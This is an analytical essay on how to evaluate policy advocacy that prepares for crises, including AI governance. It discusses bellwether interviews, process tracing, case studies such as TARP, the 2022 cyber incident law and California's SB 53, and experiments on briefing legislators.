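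In 2010 Governor Schwarzenegger signed a law creating transitional kindergarten, a new school grade for four-year-olds with autumn birthdays. Advocates then fought off cuts that the next governor, Jerry Brown, proposed between 2012 and 2015. Gavin Newsom, who took office in 2019, made preschool a priority and in 2021 signed a bill to open the grade gradually to all four-year-olds. The Packard Foundation's *Children, Families, and Communities Program* (2024) projected that the grade would serve up to 400,000 children by 2026. The state therefore adopted much of the foundation's original goal, but eight years late and without a universal programme for three-year-olds.

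Universal preschool did not arrive within five years of either the 2005 or the 2008 interviews, so pessimistic predictions would have been right both times. But a funder who gave up because of them would have missed the 2010 law on which the state built its universal programme.

The question about carrying out the policy may have been more useful than the forecast. In 2006 PACE asked whether community preschools would survive if public schools offered free places. Getting Down to Facts, a research project on California's schools, now warns that the new grade may destabilise community providers because they use income from older children to subsidise care for babies and toddlers. Insiders who understood the childcare business could have described this problem long before anyone knew when the law would pass.

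### A version for AI

A funder of AI governance groups could run a similar study in Washington. Of 40 interviewees, 20 might work on technology policy. The other 20 could include a senator's chief of staff, an official in the White House budget office, a union leader and a political editor. Nearly all of them will have used AI, so "no special connection" needs a stricter definition, such as never having worked on AI policy. An outside firm would have to send the invitations, because a letter from an AI safety group would reveal the topic.

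The evaluators would also need to decide in advance what counts as a mention of AI risk. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and another about sexual images that used people's likenesses, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Dave Min's website. A third worried that an AI system might object on moral grounds and stop American forces from taking lethal action. A group that campaigns against losing control of AI could not count that as a success. The evaluators should record mentions of AI separately from mentions of the danger the group campaigns against, and the people who classify the answers should not know which year each interview comes from.

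Suppose that 4 of 40 bellwethers mention AI risk without prompting in the first round and 12 of 40 do so two years later. The share has risen from 10% to 30%, but because the samples are small, sampling error leaves wide 95% ranges around these figures, roughly 4–23% and 18–45%. Although the ranges overlap slightly, a gap this large would appear only about 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The 95% range for the rise itself is about 2 to 37 percentage points.

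The result would be even weaker for the half of the sample with no connection to AI. If mentions in that group rose from 1 of 20 to 4 of 20, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. All these calculations also treat the interviewees as a random sample, but experts nominated them and some nominees refused.

### Telling advocacy from the news

Even a clear rise in mentions would not show that advocates caused it. A union leader with no connection to AI still follows the news, so choosing such people does not remove the effect of news coverage. If an AI system caused a major accident between the two rounds of interviews, mentions might triple without any help from advocates.

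Follow-up questions can help to separate the two explanations, provided that they come after the unprompted ones:

| Question | Answer that points to the news | Answer that points to advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| What made you think of this issue? | A widely reported incident | A briefing, or a colleague who attended one |
| When did it become a priority for you? | In the week of the incident | Before the incident, or soon after a briefing |
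| What should the government do? | "Something", or an idea from the headlines | A detailed proposal that the press has barely covered |
| Who has spoken to your office about it? | Nobody, or only reporters | A group whose own records confirm the meeting |
| Which of these organisations have you dealt with? | None, or an invented one on the list | A real one, with details of what it wanted |

The question about what the government should do is probably the most useful. People often forget where they heard an idea, but an official who describes an unusual clause from a group's draft bill is unlikely to have got it from television. Even when an interviewee credits a newspaper, advocates may have prompted the coverage by organising an open letter or giving a reporter the story.

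Evaluators can also compare offices that advocates have briefed with offices they have not. Some groups already keep the necessary records. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, reports briefing more than 200 parliamentarians in just over a year. On its page about its American work, it reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025.

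In a hypothetical study, half of the 40 interviewees in each round come from offices that a group briefs between the rounds. If mentions rise from 2 of 20 to 6 of 20 in both halves, the news is the more likely cause. If they rise from 2 to 9 among the briefed offices and from 2 to 3 among the others, the briefings look more important. The second-round total is 12 of 40 in either case. Even the gap between 9 and 3 could arise by chance about 8% of the time, and offices that accept a briefing may have been more interested to begin with. To address this difference in interest, a group could list suitable offices and choose at random which ones to approach first.

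### What policymakers have told researchers about AI

Nobody appears to have published a bellwether study of AI policy. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state committees, says little is known about what policymakers consider when they legislate on AI. The closest evidence comes from surveys that told respondents what the subject was.

In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released, researchers emailed all 7,355 American state legislators an invitation to a survey on AI policy. About 2% took part, representing 129 offices in 44 states. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports that 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Given a choice between describing AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern or as easy to address, 73% chose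 major concern.

The sample resembled the full population of legislators in sex and length of service but had too many Republicans (65% instead of 54%). The legislators who answered an email about AI were also probably more interested in it than the 98% who did not. The survey therefore lacked both of the bellwether method's protections. It shows what some legislators thought when asked about AI, but not whether they would have mentioned it unprompted.

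Agreement also weakened as the questions became more specific. While 96% supported careful management of AI, only 45% would back a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products. Formal government regulation had the support of 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans. An interviewer who asked only whether people were worried about AI would greatly overestimate support for any actual bill.

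Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern in four sets of state laws. A 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that there was any racial bias to fix. The sponsor dropped that requirement but kept one for public access to the software's workings, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, the parties split over an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that cooperation has since become harder as lobbying has grown more organised and AI has become tied to issues that already divide the parties, so the survey's figures are a poor guide to opinion in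 2026.

Two larger surveys give the best evidence that events can change officials' minds. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

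With samples this size, sampling error on the 18-point rise in support for regulation is only about six points either way. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences, and public warnings about AI also became more common in those months. Still, the most obvious cause of the change was a product launch. An advocacy group that had measured its success by local officials' opinions could have taken credit for a change it had little to do with.

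These officials wanted regulation, but many were not ready to act. In the combined results, 52% felt they were not informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make AI policy in the next few years. Bellwether interviews begin with an open question because an official can support regulation in a survey and never think about it again.

Advocates have published their own accounts of talking to politicians. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes ControlAI's meetings with members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures, and a later account covers more than 140. Such reports may help other campaigners prepare for meetings, but they are weak evidence of where AI stands on the policy agenda, because the politicians had agreed to discuss AI with someone who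 wanted to persuade them.

### Forecasting a sudden crisis

Asking insiders how likely a policy is to be adopted within five years makes sense for preschool, because they can follow the state's budget and know when the next election is. The question is much less useful to a group waiting for a crisis. In the earlier invented example, a perfectly informed bellwether would put the chance of a win within five years at about 8% for an unprepared group and 16% for a prepared one. Most people would call both "unlikely", so the answer would not show that preparation roughly doubles the chance.

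Political insiders also have no special knowledge of when an AI crisis will come. Technical experts may know more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Nobody can yet check those estimates against a record of similar forecasts, and they don't cover how a legislature would respond.

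Bellwethers can help more with that second subject. An interviewer could ask them to suppose that an AI-assisted attack has cut off power to a large city for a week. The interviewer would then ask what Congress would do in the first month, who would write the bill, and whom their own office would call first. If most expect Congress to blame a foreign government and spend more on cyberdefence, a group with a draft law on incident reporting has found a weakness in its plan. If nobody would call an outside organisation, the group needs to improve its access to these offices before it works further on the draft.

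Answers about an imaginary attack may be wrong, because people often misjudge how they will behave under pressure. A chief of staff's list of people to call is more trustworthy than their prediction of a vote, because the list describes relationships that already exist. Evaluators could test both after a smaller incident by comparing the answers with what the offices did. The interviewer should leave the scenario until last, because it reveals the topic. Anyone who has heard it should not take part in the next round.

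## Tracing the causes of past laws through case studies

Evaluators can use the drafts, votes and memoirs from a real crisis to work out whose ideas a government adopted, whereas insiders can only guess what they would do in an imaginary one. Process tracing is a way of working out what caused a single event. The investigator lists rival explanations, predicts what evidence each would have left along the way, and looks for it.

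Suppose a new law resembles a bill an advocacy group published two years earlier. Legislative staff may have copied the group's text, both texts may have come from an older source, or lawyers facing the same problem may have written similar clauses independently. The resemblance is consistent with all three explanations, but an email in which a committee lawyer asks the group for its bill would be strong evidence of copying.

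Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a test that an explanation must pass to survive. If the group published its bill after the staff had finished theirs, and had shown it to nobody before then, the staff cannot have copied it. Passing this test proves little, since thousands of other documents were also available in time. The email is a "smoking gun", which means that finding it would nearly prove the staff copied the bill, but not finding it would be only weak evidence that they didn't, because they may have spoken with the group by phone.

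### How much each piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule makes these judgements explicit. In this invented example, an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a group's draft shaped a law. The two texts turn out to match. The evaluator thinks a match is 80% likely if the draft shaped the law and 20% likely if it did not. The new estimate is:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.63, or 63%

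A committee staff member then confirms that the committee worked from the group's draft. The evaluator thinks this confirmation is 50% likely if it is true and 5% likely if it is false:

(0.63 × 0.50) / (0.63 × 0.50 + 0.37 × 0.05) = 0.94, or 94%

The second step assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the draft shaped the law. This assumption could fail if the evaluator showed the staff member the matching texts before asking, because the staff member might then agree out of politeness. If that raised the chance of a false confirmation from 5% to 25%, the final estimate would be 77%.

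The result also depends on the starting estimate. If dozens of groups had published similar drafts, 5% might be a fairer starting estimate for any one of them, and the original evidence would raise it only to 68%. An evaluator should also record answers that don't support the story. In the first version of the example, the estimate would fall from 63% to 47% if a staff member did not confirm the story.

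Even 94% is only the probability that the draft influenced the law's wording, not that it affected the law's timing or passage.

### Patton's Supreme Court case

Patton used a related approach, which the evaluator Michael Scriven calls the General Elimination Method, to evaluate a campaign to influence a US Supreme Court decision. The method starts from a known result and discards possible causes that don't fit the evidence until the most convincing one remains.

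Several foundations had committed more than $2 million to the campaign's final nine months. One of them, The Atlantic Philanthropies, commissioned the evaluation to find out whether the money had made a difference. Patton's team interviewed 45 people, including the lawyers who had argued each side before the Court. The team also read hundreds of documents, including the legal briefs, the campaign's confidential files and more than 20 scholarly works about the Court. No participant knew the whole story, so the evaluators compared the accounts and let key participants correct the drafts.

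Patton considered two main rival explanations. The justices might have decided entirely on the law and their existing views, or other outside influences might have mattered more than the campaign. Patton concluded that most of the evidence supported neither and that the campaign had "contributed significantly" to the decision.

It is hard to see how the evidence could have ruled out the first rival explanation. The justices deliberate in private, and neither they nor their clerks had said what persuaded them. Patton relied partly on research showing that justices pay attention to the society around them, which makes influence plausible but does not show that it occurred in this case. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning either, because the full report is confidential and Patton's article does not name the case. Everyone agreed to keep the report confidential because the campaign had kept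 a low profile to avoid provoking opponents, and its members feared that publicity would harm related work.

Patton also declined to say which parts of the campaign had been necessary, arguing that it had worked as a whole. That is a reasonable view of a coalition, but it does not help a funder who can afford only half of the activities next time.

The evaluation is more informative about preparation. Once the Court agreed to hear the case, the coalition had six months to submit its main briefs, but it could build on at least five years of earlier work. During those years, activists sometimes barely had enough money to continue, and many predicted that such an opportunity would come. However, this policy window was unusually clear because it had a public opening date and a fixed deadline, which an AI crisis would probably lack.

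### The bank rescue of 2008

One of the three American laws gabsherm cites in favour of advance preparation is the October 2008 bank rescue. According to the essay, the law's terms came largely from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis, but officials who worked there give a different account.

Swagel (2009) describes a memo he wrote as a senior economist at the Treasury with a colleague, Neel Kashkari, in March and April 2008, after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. It listed four options for the government: buying banks' bad mortgage assets, insuring those assets, buying shares in the banks, or refinancing risky home loans. The memo went through more than a dozen versions and outlined a $500 billion fund.

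The three-page bill was a separate document, which the Treasury sent to Congress on 20 September, five days after Lehman Brothers failed. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), also written by former Treasury officials, dates the proposal to 18 September, when Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson briefed congressional leaders. The officials had worked through the options months earlier, but the evidence does not show that they had a bill that early. They thought Congress would refuse such a fund before a crisis, and they feared that a failed request might cause the panic they wanted to prevent.

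The short bill influenced the final law, which kept the $700 billion and the Treasury's broad power to buy assets. But one clause, which would have stopped courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions, caused such anger that Congress added several layers of oversight. Swagel came to regard the bill's brevity as a communication mistake, which is some evidence against gabsherm's advice to keep proposals short.

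The House of Representatives rejected the rescue by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September. American share prices fell by almost 9% that day, and the House passed an amended version of the rescue on 3 October. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, think the fall in share prices reduced some of the opposition. The proposal was ready for both votes, so its readiness cannot explain why the second succeeded.

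The Treasury then set aside Paulson's preferred plan, which was to buy the bad assets through auctions that academic experts had helped to design. Officials learned that even small test auctions would probably have to wait until December, and the banks needed money at once, so they decided to buy shares in the banks instead. By Swagel's account, they had barely started work on the terms and finished it in four days. They could move this quickly because they had considered the option in the spring and because Congress had defined "troubled assets" broadly enough to include shares. This is stronger evidence for Dafoe's case for preparing people than for the case for preparing finished texts.

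Outsiders had proposals too. In March 2008 the economist Martin Feldstein suggested government loans that would reduce what homeowners owed on their mortgages. Treasury staff looked into how well the tax authorities would collect the debts, but they saw little political support for the idea. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, had more success in the slower reforms that followed the emergency. In 2007 she had proposed an agency to protect consumers of financial products, and Congress created one in 2010.

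### The cyber incident law of 2022

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is a clearer example of people who had a bill ready. Congress established it in 2018 to recommend ways to defend the United States against cyberattacks, and its members included sitting legislators. Three of the commissioners, King, Gallagher and Inglis, told the Senate that the Commission had published 82 recommendations in March 2020 and turned them into 54 legislative proposals, which it shared with the relevant committees. In December 2020, Americans learned that hackers had used software from the company SolarWinds to break into federal agencies.

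The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2022), a collection of its drafts, includes a complete bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In March 2022, Congress passed the *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022* on the same subject. gabsherm's essay describes the law as drawing heavily on the Commission's recommendations, and readers can partly check this by comparing the two texts.

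| | Commission's draft | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours after the company learns that one may have happened | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes that one has happened |
| Ransom payments | No separate rule | Companies must report them within 24 hours |
| Companies covered | Those that the Secretary of Homeland Security selects and notifies | Those that meet a definition CISA writes |
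| Reports to other agencies | Never a substitute for a report to CISA | Can be a substitute if the agencies have an agreement |

The shared 72-hour deadline is weak evidence of copying because it is not distinctive. European data-protection rules had used 72 hours since 2018, and American business groups lobbied for it in 2021 when some senators proposed 24 hours. If unrelated drafters would choose the same deadline 60% of the time, instead of the 20% in the invented example, the match would raise an initial estimate of 30% only to 36%. The basic design is also similar, but the Commission's publicly documented involvement is better evidence of its influence than the wording.

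Other events may well explain why the law passed. In a fact sheet on their bill, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats cited the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber incident reporting bill passes in the US House* adds that the Russia-Ukraine conflict gave the bill momentum. As SC Media reported, Congress had left the reporting rules out of the previous year's defence bill. By then the draft was more than a year old and both attacks had happened, so a ready proposal and a crisis had not been enough to get the rules passed.

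The timing suggests that the war was the final push. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Congress passed the law about two weeks later. But senators had put the rules into a new bill earlier in February. According to Industrial Cyber's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission publishes progress report, identifies areas for future action*, the Commission itself wrote that important legislation had got past old disputes over jurisdiction. The Commission probably helped shape the law and keep the idea under consideration, while when it passed depended more on events and bargaining between committees.

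The law's reporting duties depended on a rule that CISA had yet to write, so companies did not have to start reporting when the law passed. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which was already three and a half years after passage.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. According to gabsherm's essay, the act's "backbone" was surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support. Congressional records support much of this. In 2000, Senators Charles Schumer and Jon Kyl had introduced a bill to let a single court order for tracing communications apply nationwide, and the Clinton administration had proposed extending such orders to the internet. The act included both measures. It also contained money-laundering rules similar to a bill Senator Carl Levin had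 introduced in August 2001.

The Justice Department sent Congress its draft on 19 September, eight days after the attacks. Officials could hardly have written so much from scratch in that time. Still, Congress changed the draft, mainly by setting expiry dates for many of the new surveillance powers and limiting how long the government could hold foreign suspects without charge.

Outside groups also organised quickly. On 20 September a coalition of more than 150 organisations urged Congress to protect civil liberties and not to rush. The law's expiry dates are consistent with the coalition's concerns, but Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, also wanted them. An evaluator would need evidence that the coalition had influenced Armey or other negotiators before crediting it with the expiry dates.

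The people whose proposals became the core of the act were therefore officials and legislators, as in the bank rescue and the cyber law.

### Crises that crossed borders

In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues studied three international crises, which they chose partly because governments had responded to them differently. In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries led the emergency response. Governments then strengthened existing institutions. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and a group of financial regulators became the Financial Stability Board. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, even though the crisis had affected them too.

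WannaCry was malicious software that locked users out of their files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Private companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government body that had opened only the previous year, led the first response. An independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web domain. Britain later centralised its response to cyber crises, but international rules changed little. In this account, preparation mattered mainly among officials and technical experts.

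Wilkinson and colleagues use the response to COVID-19 as their example of failure. Governments argued about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and mostly acted alone. The World Health Organization (WHO) lacked the power to make them cooperate.

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compares a partly different set of crises and reaches a similar conclusion about institutions. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, one on warning other countries about accidents and one on providing help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had a starting point.

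The ozone treaty of 1987 had an even longer history, beginning in 1974, when scientists warned that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer. Industry held off regulation for a decade. By the time researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN's environment programme had a framework for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for the gases, which gave it a reason to support a treaty. Scientists outside government had identified the problem, but the solution also depended on officials and on DuPont, which had previously opposed the scientists.

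The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant makes the role of institutions less certain. It had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA still existed, but governments agreed only on a non-binding plan. They may have seen less need for new treaties because the earlier ones were in force. If so, preparation can also reduce the demand for further change, which a simple count of new laws would miss.

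The two studies also describe COVID-19 differently. Wilkinson and colleagues say there were no institutional foundations to build on, while The Option Space says relevant institutions existed but were not sufficient. Wilkinson and colleagues see little or no lasting improvement, whereas The Option Space counts the WHO's 2025 Pandemic Agreement as a binding treaty, although the agreement has no direct enforcement and the United States does not take part. Both studies proposed their conditions for success after the outcomes of the crises were known. With four or five conditions and only a few cases, reading one case differently could change which conditions seem to matter.

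### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Advocates from outside government played a larger part in a Californian AI law that did not follow a disaster. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on severe risks from the most powerful AI models. Its official sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode. In California, a sponsor is usually an outside organisation that helps develop a bill and campaigns for it.

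The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. The same day, he announced that a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop a different approach. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. Wiener had meanwhile introduced a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

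| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Expert report | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers must write, follow and publish them, with some details removed | Favours more public information | Large developers must write, follow and publish them |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Favours a reporting system | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
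| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Favours independent assessment | No compulsory audits |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No specific recommendation | Not required |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Favours protection | Protected |

Advocates could claim that most of the second bill came from their first. Newsom's supporters could credit the experts instead, and a sceptic might say that AI companies determined the second bill's content by accepting only rules they could easily follow.

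The dates help to separate these explanations. Wiener's new bill included protection for employees in February 2025, before the experts published their draft, so this part probably came from SB 1047. Wiener added the main transparency rules in July, a few weeks after the final report, and said they were based on it. But SB 1047 had also required developers to publish safety plans, so the report may have mattered more because it gave the governor a reason to accept an existing idea than because it offered new ones.

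The most revealing detail is that SB 53 does not require audits. SB 1047 required them and the experts favoured independent assessment, so a law that followed either would probably have included an outside check. The sceptic's explanation fits better. Several leading developers had already published their own safety plans by 2025, so a duty to publish them added fairly little burden, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. But the governor's own preferences could explain the same pattern, and only earlier drafts or frank interviews with the governor's staff could distinguish between the two explanations.

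The advocates still have a good case that they contributed. Newsom asked for the report while vetoing their bill, SB 1047, so without the bill there would probably have been no report. It is less clear whether California would have regulated these models anyway. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills in 2024, but most dealt with narrower matters such as fake images and the use of performers' likenesses.

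An evaluator judging the sponsors' work at the end of 2024 would have recorded a defeat, but by October 2025 the same work looked like preparation for a weaker law. The sponsors also had a legislator willing to try again, which a group with only a policy paper lacks.

### The laws that did not pass

Someone tracing the history of an American AI safety law is likely to choose SB 53 because it passed. gabsherm's three examples are also laws that passed. Starting from successful laws creates a selection problem because it leaves out the crises in which someone had a proposal ready but no law followed.

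An invented set of 100 crises shows how misleading this can be:

| | Law passed | No law passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had a proposal ready | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Nobody had a proposal ready | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| **Total** | **20** | **80** | **100** |

In this example, preparing a proposal in advance made no difference, because a law passed in 20% of crises whether or not a proposal was ready. But a researcher who studied only the 20 laws would find that 16 of them, or 80%, came from ready proposals, and could mistake this for strong evidence that preparation helps. The share is that high only because 80% of all the crises had a ready proposal.

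Tracing a law's origins is also difficult because members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills in each two-year session. Researchers who look back from a new law will usually find an earlier bill that could plausibly have led to it.

One remedy is to start from a list of proposals and see what happened to them. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) does this for the Solarium Commission's 82 recommendations. About 35% were fully implemented, 34% were close and 17% were on track, compared with 48%, 32% and 12% a year earlier. The claim in gabsherm's essay that the government had implemented roughly 80% of the recommendations seems to combine the 48% that were complete with the 32% that were only close. The fall from 48% to 35% suggests that some completed reforms did not last.

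This is a high success rate for policy proposals, but the Commission was unusually well connected. Ma's figures also do not show how similar proposals would have fared without a commission behind them, or how many of the 82 needed a crisis.

Crises in which prepared proposals failed are not hard to find:

| Crisis | What was ready | Who had prepared it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Wider powers to tap phones | The Clinton administration and the FBI | Congress left most of them out of its 1996 antiterrorism law. |
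| Sandy Hook school shooting, 2012 | Background checks on more gun sales, and a ban on some rifles | Legislators and outside campaigners | Both proposals failed in the Senate in April 2013. |
| COVID-19 in the United States, 2020 | A 69-page guide to handling outbreaks | White House staff under President Obama | The Trump administration did not follow it. |
| COVID-19 in Britain, 2020 | A national plan for a flu pandemic | Government officials | The plan did not suit the new virus, and ministers improvised. |

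These examples are not a random sample either, so they cannot show how often preparation fails, but they help explain why it does. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. An AI group takes the same risk when it writes a detailed plan for one kind of incident. The American guide was more relevant to the crisis, but it came from a previous administration, and the officials in charge were not particularly committed to it.

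The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and the attacks of 2001 come close to a natural comparison, because many of the same agencies asked Congress for broader surveillance powers after each and had proposals ready both times. In 1996 an alliance of civil libertarians and conservatives who distrusted federal agencies removed most of the proposed wiretap powers, while in 2001 only one senator voted against the PATRIOT Act. The second attack was far larger and came from abroad, and the national mood was different. An AI group with an excellent bill could likewise find Congress either receptive or hostile.

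The Senate's rejection of wider background checks after the Sandy Hook school shooting is the most discouraging case for outside advocates. A gunman had killed 20 children and six adults, campaigners had argued for wider checks for years, and around 90% of Americans supported them in polls. The compromise amendment won 54 votes but needed 60. Its supporters had public attention, a workable proposal and sponsors from both parties, but their opponents were well organised and needed only 41 senators to block it. Congress passed a significant gun law in June 2022, after another school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, but it still did not require background checks on all private sales.

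## Experiments and large samples of policy decisions

Researchers cannot use the Sandy Hook vote to estimate how often advocates succeed, because people remember it for the shooting and the result. They can avoid selecting memorable cases by running an experiment that randomly assigns which legislators hear from an advocate, or by drawing a large sample of issues before anyone knows the outcomes. Researchers cannot randomly assign crises, so the experiments test only the work that advocates do before one.

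### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two Purdue University political scientists who also worked on the survey of state legislators, ran an experiment with a non-partisan AI think tank. They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic and international competition or AI's ethical implications.

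The experiment measured engagement by clicks on the links, and by registration for and attendance at a webinar for legislators that December. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that engagement was 28% higher with expert information than with the control email, and 34% higher with a story. Stories did about as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. Ethics attracted as much interest as competition, regardless of party.

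A large relative increase can still mean few additional responses. Suppose that 2,400 offices received each kind of email and that 5% of the control group responded (both numbers are invented). Then 120 offices would have responded in the control group, about 154 to expert information and 161 to stories. Stories and expertise would differ by only seven offices, and sampling error alone could produce a difference of more than 30. The experiment is good evidence that stories are not much worse than expertise, but it cannot show that the two are exactly equal.

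The links also differed. A staff member who ignored a think tank's home page might click on a story about a wrongful arrest out of curiosity, without becoming more interested in AI policy. Still, a click is better evidence than the number of emails sent, since it shows that someone opened the message and wanted to see more.

Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed an AI law. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most but are harder to reach.

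For a group preparing for a crisis, the experiment shows that a little-known subject can get some attention from busy offices at almost no cost. It also suggests that a group with many researchers and no storytellers is missing an easy opportunity. It does not show whether anyone who clicked would remember the group a year later.

### Briefings on real bills

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, measured an outcome much closer to a law. Zelizer worked for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, and privately briefed its members on non-partisan, technical research about randomly selected bills. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that the experiment involved about 75 legislators and 16 bills in a Southern state.

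On average, legislators were 60% more likely to support a bill if it was selected for briefings. For example, if a bill would normally have had ten co-sponsors, the briefings would have raised the number to 16. One briefing was critical of its bill because of a drafting flaw. Legislators who heard it were less likely to co-sponsor the bill or vote for it, so briefings can also help stop a proposal.

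Legislators who were already inclined to support a bill became convinced, but those unlikely to support it did not. In the hypothetical committee described earlier, this kind of briefing might turn Member A into a co-sponsor without changing the hostile chair's position.

Information also spread between colleagues. According to the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise*, the office mates of briefed legislators changed their behaviour too. The same page describes Christian Fong's finding that when members of Congress joined a new committee mid-term, the colleagues who usually co-sponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. A group with time for only a few briefings might therefore do best to brief legislators whom others follow.

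Zelizer's experiment is probably the best evidence in favour of preparing people and relationships, but it matters who does the briefing. Zelizer worked on the staff of a caucus that was trusted partly because its members had different parties and ideologies. An AI safety group that wants a particular bill to pass may not be trusted as much. A technically trained fellow in a legislator's office is a closer match. The experiment also measured support for bills that were already before the legislature, and a group waiting for a crisis usually has no such bill.

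### Whether the public leads Congress

Some campaigners, including Holly Elmore, would rather prepare the public than brief officials. This can work only if politicians notice what the public is talking about. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of this in tweets from 2017 to 2019. The data included 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 articles in *The New York Times*.

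Schiff compared the weekly totals and found that when public messages rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a number varies), Congress posted about 22% more messages about AI in the same week. The reverse effect was about 2%. A second method, which checked whether one group's messages came before another's, also suggested that the public led Congress.

The 22% rise was tiny in absolute terms. Members of Congress together posted fewer than seven messages about AI in an average week, so the increase was about one and a half messages a week.

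The pattern was weaker for the subjects many advocates care about. Public discussion of AI and innovation was associated with a 20% rise in Congress's messages on the subject. The rises for ethics and international competition were 13% and 4%, and either could be due to chance. Schiff concludes that the public had no special role in drawing attention to AI's ethical problems. That is a fair reading, but the estimates for innovation and ethics are too imprecise to show a real difference between them.

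Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics grew from almost nothing to about half. Among the public's AI messages, it rose only from 5–6% to 8%, so something other than these messages must explain most of the increase in Congress. Schiff notes that people who post about AI are not typical of the public, and many may have been more interested in the technology than in its risks.

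The study also leaves out focusing events. If an incident made both the public and Congress post about AI, both post counts would rise even if neither group influenced the other. On advance preparation, the study can show at most that public and congressional attention were connected before ChatGPT. It does not test whether a better-informed public would have led Congress to pass a different law.

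### Why a click may not predict influence in a crisis

When nothing dramatic is happening, an advocate's main problem is getting officials to think about AI, and a good story can help. After a serious incident, every office will already be thinking about AI, so an email that draws attention to it will add very little. Officials will need a proposal they can use and someone they trust to explain it.

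The people involved may also be different. A junior aide can decide to attend a webinar, but party leaders, committee chairs and the president's staff are likely to negotiate an emergency law. Possibly none of them saw the email, and any who did will have hundreds of new messages, many from companies and campaigners who had ignored the subject until that week.

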